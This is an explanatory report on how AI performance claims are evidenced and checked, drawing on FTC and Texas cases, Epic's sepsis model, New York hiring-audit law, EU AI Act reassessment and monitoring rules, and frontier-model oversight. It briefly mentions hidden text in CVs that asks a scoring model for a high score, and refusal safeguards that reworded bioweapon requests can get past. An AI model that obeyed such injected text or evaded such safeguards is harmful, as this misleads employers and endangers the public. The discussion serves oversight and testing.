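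IntelliVision submitted its algorithms to the US standards institute NIST for testing in 2019, 2022 and 2023, and NIST published the results. The FTC's *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp* recounts that error rates differed by sex and region of birth. In December 2023, the algorithms were not among the 100 best at recognising the same person in two photographs. The training set contained pictures of about 100,000 people, plus variants of those pictures generated by software. IntelliVision had no tests to support its claims about bias, and its tests with photos and videos were not enough to support a claim without exceptions.

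A customer could therefore have disproved the claim about market-leading accuracy by looking at a public website. The claim about bias was harder to check because IntelliVision never defined the word. Ferguson (2024), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, argued that bias can mean something other than unequal error rates, and that the complaint did not adopt a definition. But a company that leaves the word undefined has to have evidence for every reasonable interpretation of its claim, including that error rates are equal.

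This makes the seller responsible for vague claims. It was one commissioner's opinion, but it rests on policies the agency has had since 1984. As under the AI Act, a company would be safer stating the measured error rate for each group.

The final order dates from 8 January 2025, according to Faegre Drinker's *FTC Sends a Reminder to Facial Recognition Tech Companies* (2025). IntelliVision may now claim accuracy, effectiveness or lack of bias only if it already has competent and reliable testing to support the claim. The FTC's *IntelliVision Technologies Corp.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024) lists what the company must record about each test, including the number of images and the number of different people in them. The company can therefore no longer present many pictures of the same people as pictures of many different people.

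The FTC's *Selling facial recognition technology or other biometric information technologies* (2024) advises companies that they need proof when they make a claim, and that testing afterwards is not enough. A company that tests a claim only after making it has therefore broken the rule, even if the results support the claim.

### Clinical summaries with one severe error in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells a generative AI product that summarises patients' condition and treatment for hospital staff. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000, where a hallucination is a statement the model has made up. The Texas Attorney General investigated, concluded that the company's accuracy metrics were probably wrong, and announced a settlement in September 2024. At least four major hospitals in the state were using the product.

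Pieces objected that the press release "misrepresents" the agreement, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. The case shows that the evidence did not satisfy an investigator, but the true error rate is unknown because the state did not publish its own figure.

By the rule of three, proving such a low rate would require about 300,000 summaries with no severe hallucinations. Pieces had produced more than 5.4 million, which is enough, but someone would have to compare each of the 300,000 with the patient's record. At five minutes each, that would take 25,000 hours, or more than twelve years for one full-time reviewer.

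The rate also depends on what counts as severe. Reviewers who find 40 invented statements in 100,000 summaries would report a rate of 1 per 100,000 if they classify one as severe, and 10 per 100,000 if they classify ten as severe. A hospital cannot interpret the figure without knowing whether an invented penicillin allergy would count.

Under the settlement, if Pieces advertises such a metric again, it must either disclose the metric's definition and how it is calculated, or hire an independent auditor and keep its advertising consistent with the auditor's findings. Neither FTC order requires a company to give customers this kind of information.

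### A sepsis alarm outside its developer's data

Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, built a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals had adopted it. Epic developed the original version with data from three health systems and reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

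In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. The AUC was 0.63. At the alert threshold they examined, the model raised an alarm in 6,971 stays, of which 843 (12%) involved sepsis. It missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases (67%).

Epic replied that hospitals need to tune the model before using it, and that the study had not accounted for this. If so, the published AUC was for a tuned model, and a hospital that used the model without tuning it had no performance figure for the version it was using.

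The model also used doctors' antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics often suspects an infection already, so an alarm that follows the order may be correct without being useful. In 2022, Epic revised the model to rely less on these orders, changed its definition of when sepsis begins and advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients before using it. The 2021 results therefore apply to a version Epic has since replaced. A later Michigan study of the original version found that it did little better than chance when researchers counted only scores from before doctors began acting on a suspicion of sepsis.

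### What authorised medical devices disclose

Hospitals used Epic's model without an FDA authorisation. The FDA publishes a summary of its review for devices it has authorised, and this is often the only account of the testing that a hospital can read. Windecker and colleagues (2025) examined the public documents for 903 AI devices. About 56% of the documents reported a clinical performance study, and 24% stated that the manufacturer had not done one. Of the documents that reported a study, fewer than a third gave results by sex and about a quarter gave them by age group.

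These percentages measure what the summaries disclose. The FDA's reviewers may have seen results that do not appear in the summaries, and some devices may have had laboratory tests instead of a clinical study. But a hospital with many elderly patients cannot learn from most of the summaries whether a device works as well for them as for younger patients. European hospitals could face a similar problem, because the AI Act does not make the test report public.

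### New York's bias audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary of the results on their websites. They must also notify applicants.

The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer with a ratio of 0.3 can still comply by publishing it.

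*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that five months after the law took effect, 155 students posing as job seekers searched for audit results from 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may have used no tool that the law covers, and others may have emailed their notices or put the audit on an obscure page.

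Employers also have wide discretion to decide that the law does not cover them. It applies if the tool's score outweighs every other criterion, is the only factor or can overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use the same software and only one need an audit, depending on how much weight each gives the score. Outsiders cannot see that weighting, so they cannot tell whether an employer with no audit has broken the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

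The AI Act similarly lets a provider conclude that its system poses no significant risk even though Annex III lists its use. But the provider must document this conclusion, and a system that profiles people is always high-risk, so the provider of a tool that ranks applicants could hardly use this exception.

#### What the published audits contain

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. An industry report had found that over 98% of those companies use software to manage job applications, though much of it may fall outside the law. The city keeps no central collection, and some employers or auditors replaced the previous year's audit with the new one at the same web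 address, so the two could be compared only if somebody had saved the old one.

Many audits lacked demographic data for some applicants, which can change the result. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women. The ratio of women's rate to men's is 0.84. Another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If all of them were women and the tool advanced 15, the true rate for women is 57 of 150, or 38%, and the ratio falls to 0.76. Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data could often hide a ratio below 0.8.

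The metric can also fail to show a difference between groups. For tools that score applicants, the metric set by the law is based on how many people in each group score above the median. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 530 men and 470 women score above it. The ratio of women to men is 0.89. If the employer interviews only the 100 highest scorers, and 70 of them are men, the ratio among those interviewed is 0.43. The audit would be accurate, but it would describe a cut-off that the employer does not use.

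Some audits used "test data", which under this law means any data not from real use of the tool. These data can help before a tool has many users, but they cannot show what happened to the people who applied.

#### Why employers may prefer not to publish

The law's maximum penalty is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year. A published audit with a low ratio could help a rejected applicant win a discrimination case that costs the company far more. Consumer Reports' *New Research* reports that the researchers suspect lawyers may therefore advise companies to withhold unfavourable audits.

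In the audits from the student investigation, 96% of the 386 impact ratios were above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, or employers with poor results may not have published them. The figures could look the same in either case, so the published audits do not show which explanation is correct.

Employers also depend on vendors for the evidence, because most lease their tools and the vendor holds the training data and the software. The law nevertheless places the duties on the employer. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) explains that the auditor has to decide how to get access, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Two auditors could both follow the rules and still examine the same tool quite differently. The AI Act avoids part of this problem by placing the main duties on the provider.

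#### The audit of the enforcement

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mainly in response to complaints. An applicant who does not know that an employer used a tool has no reason to complain, and an employer that publishes nothing is less likely to attract attention.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of this enforcement. It covered July 2023 to June 2025, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. The department had checked 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). One company may account for several of these instances, but the difference between the two counts is too large to be explained by disagreement about borderline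 cases.

The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of the reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department has agreed to adopt most of the 13 recommendations. Better reviews would catch incomplete audits, but the department would still struggle to find employers that wrongly decide the law does not cover them.

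### The causes compared

The table groups the cases by what was wrong with the evidence. The last column lists the record that a reader of the file would have needed in order to notice the problem.

| Cause | Case | What the check found | Record that would expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | IntelliVision, "zero gender or racial bias" | No testing to support the claim | Error rates for each group |
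| Test on the wrong data | Workado, 98.3% accuracy | At most 74.5% on non-academic text | Source of the test data |
| Test on the wrong data | Epic, AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.63 at another hospital | Results from hospitals not used in development |
| Metric that can flatter | Pieces, under 1 severe error in 100,000 | Texas doubted the figure and published no other | Definition of "severe" and the individual verdicts |
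| Metric that can flatter | New York audits of scoring tools | Rates above the median, whatever cut-off the employer uses | The employer's actual cut-off |
| Evidence not published | FDA-authorised devices | Clinical study reported for 56% | The manufacturer's full test report |
| Evidence not published | New York employers | 18 audit reports from 391 employers | A public register of tools and audits |

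None of these causes explains IntelliVision's claim about its software's accuracy. NIST had tested the software properly and published the results, but the company advertised the opposite of what they showed.

A missing test is probably the easiest problem for an assessor to find, because there is no report. A test on the wrong data is harder to notice because the report is genuine and the calculation may be correct. In Workado's case, the assessor would have had to ask what kind of text the students used. A flattering metric takes still more work to detect, because the assessor needs the individual outputs to recalculate the result with a better definition.

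When a company has good evidence but keeps it private, more testing would not help. This is mainly a problem for customers and the people affected, because a notified body or market surveillance authority can demand the file. The remedy is a duty to publish, but New York's experience suggests that such a duty works poorly if the company decides whether the duty applies and publishing a bad result would hurt it more than publishing nothing.

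### How common the problem is

These cases cannot be used to estimate what share of AI claims lack support, because enforcement agencies choose cases they expect to win, often after a complaint or against a company whose advertising is unusually bold. Agencies could win a hundred cases whether 1% or half of all claims were unsupported. Settlements also leave the facts largely untested. The FTC needs only "reason to believe" that a company broke the law to issue a complaint, and no judge weighed the evidence against Workado or IntelliVision.

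These studies have different limits. The Michigan researchers tested one model at one hospital, and the model was an obvious choice because it was widely used. The New York studies could examine only what employers had published. The study of medical devices comes closest to covering a whole market, but it counted what the documents disclose and did not test whether the devices work.

Estimating how common unsupported claims are would require a random sample. An authority could draw 100 accuracy claims from all the hiring tools on sale and ask each provider for the test report. If 30 of the claims had no adequate report, the share among all such claims would probably be between 21% and 40%. Market surveillance authorities could do this once the high-risk rules apply, but they would have to choose providers at random rather than wait for complaints.

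## How long evidence stays valid when the system changes

A test report describes the version tested. After Epic revised its sepsis model in 2022, the Michigan figures and Epic's own earlier figures no longer described the product on sale. Many AI products change far more often. Providers retrain models on new data, edit the prompts (written instructions) they give a language model, and change cut-off scores. A supplier may also replace a language model but keep its name, so a hiring tool built on it can start ranking people differently even though the tool's provider has not changed its code.

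The AI Act sets no expiry date for test results. A notified body's certificate lasts at most four years for Annex III uses and five for AI in regulated products, unless the body reassesses the system and extends it. A provider under internal control gets no certificate, so it has no fixed date for reviewing its evidence. Whether it must review that evidence depends largely on how the law classifies each change to the system.

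### When a change requires a new assessment

Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. A change is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment and it either affects compliance with the Section 2 requirements or modifies the intended purpose.

A new purpose is often easy to recognise. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a retailer that buys a tool for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs and later uses it to choose employees for promotion as well. The retailer feeds it attendance records and adds a feature that analyses candidates' video recordings. These changes would probably be a substantial modification, which would make the retailer the provider. The outcome is much less clear if the retailer only lowers the cut-off in the vendor's settings or retrains the model on the past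 year's applications.

Effects on compliance are harder to judge because the Act uses two wordings. Article 3(23) covers a change if compliance "is affected". Recital 128, which Ferrario (2026) quotes in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, covers any change that "may affect" compliance and gives a new operating system as an example. Almost every replacement of a language model would be a substantial modification under the recital's wording, whereas under the article's a provider could test the new model first and go ahead if the system still met the requirements equally well. The article is binding and the recital only helps to interpret it, but the provider needs the test results under either wording.

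The Commission was still preparing guidelines on this in June 2026, and they do not seem to have appeared since. Schnurr recommends that routine updates stay outside the rule, so that providers are not afraid to improve their systems. His paper belongs to a series that Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported, and such companies would benefit from a narrow rule. He also suggests a periodic check on whether many small updates add up to a substantial one. Six updates that each add half a percentage point would raise a miss rate from 7% to 10%, even if each looked minor. A provider can catch this by comparing each new version with both the previous version and the one it originally assessed.

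Schnurr points out that under the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on product rules, when a modified product needs a new assessment, the manufacturer need not repeat tests of aspects that the modification does not affect.

When a notified body has issued the certificate, that body decides whether a change to the system requires a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate. Annex VII of the AI Act requires the provider to tell the body about any intended change that could affect compliance or the intended purpose, and about any such change it discovers afterwards. If the casino software's provider wanted to raise the watchlist limit from 2,000 photographs to 5,000, the body could examine new false match tests and issue a supplement. The European Union applied other parts of Annex VII to AI in regulated products, but not this rule, so changes to those systems follow the product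 law's own procedure. Under internal control, the provider of a hiring tool classifies its own updates.

Providers of some older systems have a reason to classify updates as minor. A hiring tool that is exempt because it was on sale before December 2027 loses the exemption if its design changes significantly. To avoid the tool's first conformity assessment, its provider could keep an outdated language model, or install a better one and describe the change as maintenance.

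### Changes planned in advance

Under Article 43(4), if a system continues to learn after sale, changes to it and its performance are not substantial modifications as long as the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. This exception may not cover replacing a language model, because that is not continued learning. However, the definition of a substantial modification also excludes any change that the provider foresaw or planned.

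The Act does not specify how detailed the plan has to be. If it were enough to write "We may replace the language model from time to time", a provider could switch to any other model without reassessment.

The United States has a more developed version of the same idea. Since December 2022, medical device law has let the FDA authorise a predetermined change control plan together with a device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new submission for each one. The FDA's guidance, first issued in final form in December 2024, divides the plan into three parts:

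- a description of the modifications, which lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make
- a modification protocol, which sets out how it will collect data, retrain the model, test it against acceptance criteria and release the update
- an impact assessment, which weighs the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together.

Caption Guidance, which the FDA authorised in February 2020, is an early example of a device with a change control plan. The software helps medical staff who are not ultrasound specialists take usable pictures of the heart. The FDA's 2021 action plan for AI devices drew attention to the manufacturer's use of the plan. The regulation for this type of device requires a protocol that sets out the metrics, acceptance criteria and analytical methods for testing future changes, and identifies the level of change that could significantly affect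 safety or effectiveness. The manufacturer can release a retrained version to hospitals without another FDA review if it stays within the protocol and passes its tests.

The provider of the hiring tool could write a similar plan that names the replacement of the language model as a planned change, requires a repeat of the main test, and bars any release that misses 10% or more of qualified applicants with career gaps. It is uncertain whether European authorities would accept this as "planned", but it would be much easier to defend than the one-sentence version. A tool that now misses 7% of these applicants could still worsen to 9% through updates that all comply with the plan, so the provider should also limit how much worse a new version may be than the assessed one.

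### When two versions count as the same

In a philosophical account, Ferrario proposes that two versions are the same system if they have the same function, the same "trustworthiness profile" and the same "trustworthiness level". The profile is the set of requirements that define proper functioning, with their metrics and thresholds. The level is how well the system meets those requirements at a given time.

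Ferrario illustrates this with a program that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. During an outbreak, the provider retrains it overnight for about a month and adds fairness constraints and a new kind of explanation. Accuracy stays stable, and the provider insists the system is the same. Unless the provider had planned the changes, it is probably a new system under his conditions, because the fairness constraints and explanations alter the profile.

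The conditions also apply to two products on sale at the same time. If one company sells a hiring tool under two brand names and an authority finds a fault in one, the authority has to decide whether the finding covers the other. Ferrario argues that the Act gives no test for this.

Under Ferrario's audit checklist, tests, documents and corrective actions can carry over from one version to the other only if all three conditions hold, and then only for a stated period and with stated triggers for a new check. Requiring all three seems too strict, because a test of whether the system logs a changed cut-off remains informative even if the model's accuracy has fallen. The Blue Guide's approach of repeating only the affected tests is more practical. Ferrario's conditions are more useful for deciding whether the law should treat the system as new.

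Ferrario also proposes combining accuracy, safety, fairness and other properties into one score with a few broad bands. A provider would consider reassessment when the score fell into a lower band, but not for small changes within a band. The weight of each property would depend on the system and its designer, who would have to declare and justify the weights. He presents the framework as a conceptual tool and has not tested it as a compliance procedure.

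### A supplier replaces the language model

Version 3.3 of the hiring tool uses a language model released on 4 March 2027. Suppose the supplier replaces that model in February 2028 but keeps the product name. The tool still selects applications for office jobs, and the provider keeps the same metrics and limits, so the function and the profile have not changed. The level is unknown until the provider measures it with the new model.

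The provider runs the new model on the 10,000 applications from its last test, with these illustrative results:

| Qualified applicants missed | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| With a career gap | 70 of 1,000 (7%) | 96 of 1,000 (9.6%) |
| Without a gap | 45 of 1,000 (4.5%) | 26 of 1,000 (2.6%) |
| Average, if one in five has a gap | 5% | 4% |

The new model is better on average, so a combined score based mainly on average accuracy would rise. But the tool now fails both criteria. The confidence interval for people with gaps reaches 11.6%, above the limit of 10%, and the difference between the groups has grown from 2.5 to 7 points, above the limit of 5. Combined scores can hide such failures, which is a serious weakness. The Act's requirements also apply separately, so high average accuracy does not excuse poor results for one group.

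Even if the rates had been equal, with each model missing 70 people with gaps, the two models could have missed different people. An applicant who complains needs to know which model scored her, so the log has to record it.

The old test set may also be less useful now. If the provider sent the 10,000 applications through the supplier's servers, the supplier may have kept them and trained the new model on them. This probably matters little if the supplier never saw the recruiters' verdicts, but a fresh sample would remove the doubt.

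It is simpler for the provider to test the new model on archived applications than on a small share of live ones. Schnurr warns that a live trial could count as deploying a modified system, since the Act's exemption for research and testing before sale does not cover testing in real-world conditions. A separate legal route for such tests requires a testing plan, registration and the consent of the people involved, among other safeguards.

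The table sorts the provider's existing evidence by whether it depends on the language model.

| Earlier evidence | After the replacement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rates, and share of shortlisted applicants who are qualified | Rerun | The model affects every score |
| Cut-off of 70 points | Check on separate data before the main test | The new model may score everybody higher or lower |
| Deleting phrases such as "returning to work" | Rerun | The new model may react to other phrases |
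| One-column and two-column CVs | Rerun | The new model may cope differently with badly extracted text |
| Hidden text in CVs that asks for a high score | Rerun | Models differ in how easily such text misleads them |
| Recruiters' understanding of the explanations | Rerun | The reasons for low scores may have changed |
| Stopping the ranking within ten seconds | Repeat a few trials | The control is the same, but a slower model could delay it |
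| Conversion of employment dates into months | Stands, if ordinary code does it | The model plays no part |
| Log test with 205 events | Stands, after a check that entries name the new release | The logging service is separate |
| Recruiters' verdicts on who is qualified | Stand | The recruiters judged without the tool |
| Quality management certificate | Stands | It never covered the error rate |

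To tell which rows of the table are still valid, the provider has to know how the parts of the system are connected. If the provider had moved the date conversion into the language model, the old test of that conversion would not apply to the new version. With a short record of which component each test depends on, the provider could make this table in an afternoon.

### Monitoring after sale

Performance can also fall when nobody has changed the system. The tool may receive more CVs written by AI, or an employer may start advertising a kind of office job that did not exist when the provider collected its test data. Article 72 therefore requires the provider to collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's lifetime, so that it can evaluate whether the system still meets the Section 2 requirements. Customers may supply some of the data.

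The main difficulty is that correct answers arrive late or never. An employer may know after six months whether a new employee was a good choice, but it doesn't learn how the people the tool rejected would have done. The provider can combine quick signals that reveal little about errors with slower ones that reveal more. The triggers below are examples.

| Measurement | Delay | Blind spot | Trigger for a retest |
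|---|---|---|---|
| Scores for 200 invented applications, rerun every night | One day | Changes among real applicants | More changed scores than in normal operation |
| Languages, file types and share with career gaps | One day | Errors that occur with a familiar mix | A mix outside the tested range |
| Shortlisting rates with and without a gap | One month | Whether rejected people were qualified | Difference 3 points above its level in the test for two months |
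| Recruiters' review of 500 random rejections | One month | Small increases in errors | 13 or more qualified people |
| Assessments of new employees | Six months or more | Everybody the tool rejected | More poor assessments than before the last update |

The nightly run is the best protection against an unannounced replacement by the supplier. The 200 applications are always the same, so a sudden shift in their scores means that something in the system has changed. The provider still does not know whether the new scores are better or worse.

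The review of rejections comes closest to measuring errors. Suppose employers send 8,000 applications a month, 1,600 of them from qualified people, and the tool wrongly rejects 5% of those. Roughly 5,600 rejections would then include 80 qualified people, so a random sample of 500 should contain about 7. If the error rate doubles to 10%, the sample should contain about 14. With a trigger of 13, the provider has roughly a two-in-three chance of noticing the change in the first month and almost a 90% chance within two. If nothing has changed, it will get a false alarm in 2% to 3% of months. To monitor people with career gaps, the provider would need a separate sample of their applications.

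If a retest shows that the tool no longer meets the requirements, the provider must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate, under Article 20.

Article 72 also requires monitoring to analyse interactions between connected systems where relevant. Schnurr describes a hospital in which one program estimates the risk of an operation, and another uses that estimate to set its threshold for raising an alarm on the ward. An update makes the first program more accurate for elderly patients. Its provider had planned the update, so it is probably not a substantial modification. But the ward program now receives risk estimates unlike those in its tests, and it may miss patients whom it would previously have flagged. The evidence for the ward program is now weaker, even though that program's provider changed nothing and may not know about the update.

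The monitoring plan is part of the technical documentation, so an assessor can examine the measurements and triggers before the system is sold. The original Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template for the plan by February 2026. The European Union has replaced that requirement with guidance, due by 2 September 2027, that includes a voluntary template. Providers now have more freedom to fit the plan to their organisation, but those who wait for the guidance will have only three months before the rules apply to hiring tools.

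### What a provider can demand from a model supplier

Article 25(4) requires a written agreement between provider and supplier that covers all the help the provider needs to comply fully with the Act. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* that parliamentary officials wanted to extend cooperation duties to providers of general-purpose models and make breaches punishable. The final amendment added AI models to the list of supplies that need such an agreement.

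The article does not list what the agreement must contain. For the hiring tool, the provider would need at least:

- a fixed identifier for each release, and notice before a replacement
- access to the old and new releases side by side for long enough to rerun the tests
- known limitations, such as poor performance on German CVs
- a promise not to train on the provider's test data.

The AI Office may recommend voluntary model contract terms, which would help small providers that cannot negotiate with a large supplier. The supplier can still protect its trade secrets, so it may refuse to reveal its training data. The provider then cannot rule out that the training data overlaps with its own test data.

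The company that signs the agreement may not have the information. Many firms rent models through a cloud company and have no contract with the developer (Schnurr 2026, *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*). An AI agent may also call a search engine whose operator does not know that a high-risk system is using it. Written agreements with every such service seem unlikely.

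Suppliers may also try to exclude high-risk uses. An original provider that does so has no duty under Article 25(2) to help a new provider, but Article 25(4) has no such exception for component suppliers. Schnurr considers it unclear whether a supplier that has ruled out high-risk use still has duties under Article 25(4) when its product is used in a hiring tool. A provider that builds on a model whose terms forbid recruitment can probably expect no help from the model's supplier.

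The provider still has to demonstrate compliance if a supplier discloses too little. If the supplier writes that it considers its training data confidential, the provider can document why evidence is missing but still lacks that evidence. Testing the finished product can provide some of it, because the provider can measure miss rates without knowing how the model works. These tests cannot establish where the training data came from or whether the model will be the same next week.

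Article 25 covers any third party that substantially modifies a high-risk system, so read literally, it could make a supplier that replaces its model without notice the new provider of the hiring tool. The legislators probably had customers and resellers in mind, so the hiring company would be unwise to rely on that reading. It would do better to change supplier or to run a fixed copy of an open-weight model (one that anyone can download) on its own servers. The model would then change only when the company installed a new release, but the company would also have to find and fix the model's faults itself.

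## Evidence about general-purpose and frontier models

The AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models, such as Claude, separately from high-risk systems, in Chapter V. Conformity assessment applies to high-risk systems, and its tests start from a system's intended purpose. A general-purpose model has no single purpose, because customers use it to screen CVs, write software and explain chemistry. It does not go through a conformity assessment of its own, and it has no notified body, certificate or CE marking. A high-risk system built on it, such as a hiring tool, still needs the full assessment.

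Article 55 of the Act adds duties for models with systemic risk, meaning that their capabilities could cause harm on a very large scale. The Act presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The provider must test the model, including by attacking it, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft. The Act sets no figure for how much risk is acceptable, just as Article 15 sets none for accuracy.

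Until harmonised standards exist, a provider can rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance. The code does not create a presumption of conformity, and signing it is voluntary. A provider that does not sign must demonstrate compliance by other adequate means. Meta refused to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

### What the Code of Practice asks providers to show

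Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) set out how a provider can meet the Article 55 duties in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. They wrote its Safety and Security chapter as independent experts appointed by the European Commission. The Commission describes the chapter as relevant only to the small number of companies with the most advanced models.

Each of these companies writes a framework that sets out the risks it will look for, the events that trigger an evaluation and the people responsible. The framework is mostly process control. The evidence belongs in a separate model report, which the company gives to the Commission's AI Office when it releases a model. In this report the company must justify its decision that the risks are acceptable, much as in a safety case, and state the conditions under which the justification would fail. The report also includes the evaluation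 results and any reports by outside evaluators.

For each relevant evaluation, the provider must supply at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs, and the AI Office can ask for more. Five samples are enough to see what kind of test it was, but not to check the result. If a model misbehaves in 5% of runs, five random runs will all look fine 77% of the time.

Samwald and colleagues require evaluations to have internal validity (the result is correct for the test setting), external validity (it also holds outside that setting) and reproducibility. Suppose a provider claims that its safeguard blocks at least 99% of requests for help with making a biological weapon. Office staff type in 300 such requests, and the safeguard blocks them all. This is just enough to support the claim with 95% confidence, but only for requests like these. A trained biologist who rewords a refused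 request fifty times may get past the safeguard much more often, so the test has little external validity.

The provider must also try to bring out the model's full abilities, for example by giving it the tools that a determined criminal would have. This matters more than it does for ordinary products because a badly run test of a dangerous ability makes the model look safer. With a hiring tool, a badly run test usually makes the product look worse, so the provider has a reason to fix the test.

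Outside evaluation is the Code's main check on this evidence. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists two exceptions. A provider does not need outside evaluators if its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies with the Code, or if it cannot appoint a qualified evaluator.

The exception for similar models avoids repeating months of work after a minor update. But similarity depends partly on benchmark results, and a new model can match an old one's scores even if its refusals are easier to get around. The exception for a lack of evaluators is harder to defend, because the small number of organisations that can do this work has no bearing on how safe a model is.

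### What the Commission can demand

The duties for these models began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Under Article 91 of the Act, it can require documents and information from a provider. If these are not enough to judge compliance, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model under Article 92 or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access to the model through its programming interface or other technical means, including source code. It can then ask the provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

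A provider that refuses a request for information, or gives incorrect or misleading information, can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Because the maximum is the same for both, the incentive to answer truthfully is better designed here than for high-risk systems.

As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have announced an evaluation or a fine under these powers. It may have requested information without announcing it. Nobody outside the Commission and the providers can therefore tell yet how closely it reads the model reports.

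### Three American state laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws for large frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes the California and New York laws, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) covers the Illinois law.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
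|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Start of 2027 |
| Published safety framework | Required | Required | Required |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Required |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |
| Evidence that a safeguard works | Developer's own summary of its risk assessments | Much as in California | Depends on what the auditor examines |

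A framework under these laws is a statement of policy. A developer could write that it "applies layered safeguards against biological misuse" without measuring how often they fail. California goes somewhat further by requiring large developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments before releasing a new model, including the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The law does not prescribe a metric or a threshold, and a summary seldom contains enough detail for anyone to recalculate the results.

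California also bars large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they follow their frameworks, so the state can hold them to their published promises. As a side effect, precise promises are riskier to publish than vague ones. If a developer promises to stop 99% of attacks, a test can show that it stops only 95%, but it is hard to prove that a developer failed to apply "layered safeguards".

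Incident reports provide evidence about real use, but only after something has gone wrong. A year without reports could mean that the safeguards work or that nobody noticed the failures. New York's shorter reporting deadline helps officials respond sooner but does not settle which explanation is right.

The first Illinois audits are more than a year away, but they could supply evidence that the other two laws don't require. Illinois will have the strongest evidence requirement of the three if auditors try to break the safeguards and publish how often they succeed. An audit that only checks whether the developer followed its framework will have the same limits as a quality management certificate.

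### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR, a California nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. None of these laws required the examination, which was unusually deep for an outside check of a frontier developer. Such a speedup matters for safety because a company that uses its models to help build their successors may reach dangerous capabilities before anyone has prepared for them.

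The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data. The assessment therefore largely avoids the problem of assessors being paid by the provider.

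*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out, however, that Anthropic could decline individual requests and that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. METR analysed Anthropic's records of how those models had performed and did not measure their performance itself. An assessor of a hiring tool who worked this way would read the provider's test results without running the tool.

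METR's main conclusion was that Anthropic is likely improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The benchmark evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the score had risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

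That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other reasonable assumptions about the benchmarks, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies. METR itself would not have been surprised by a true figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. Quoting only "1.9, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8" would therefore make the finding look firmer than it is. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so the result may not carry over to messier work.

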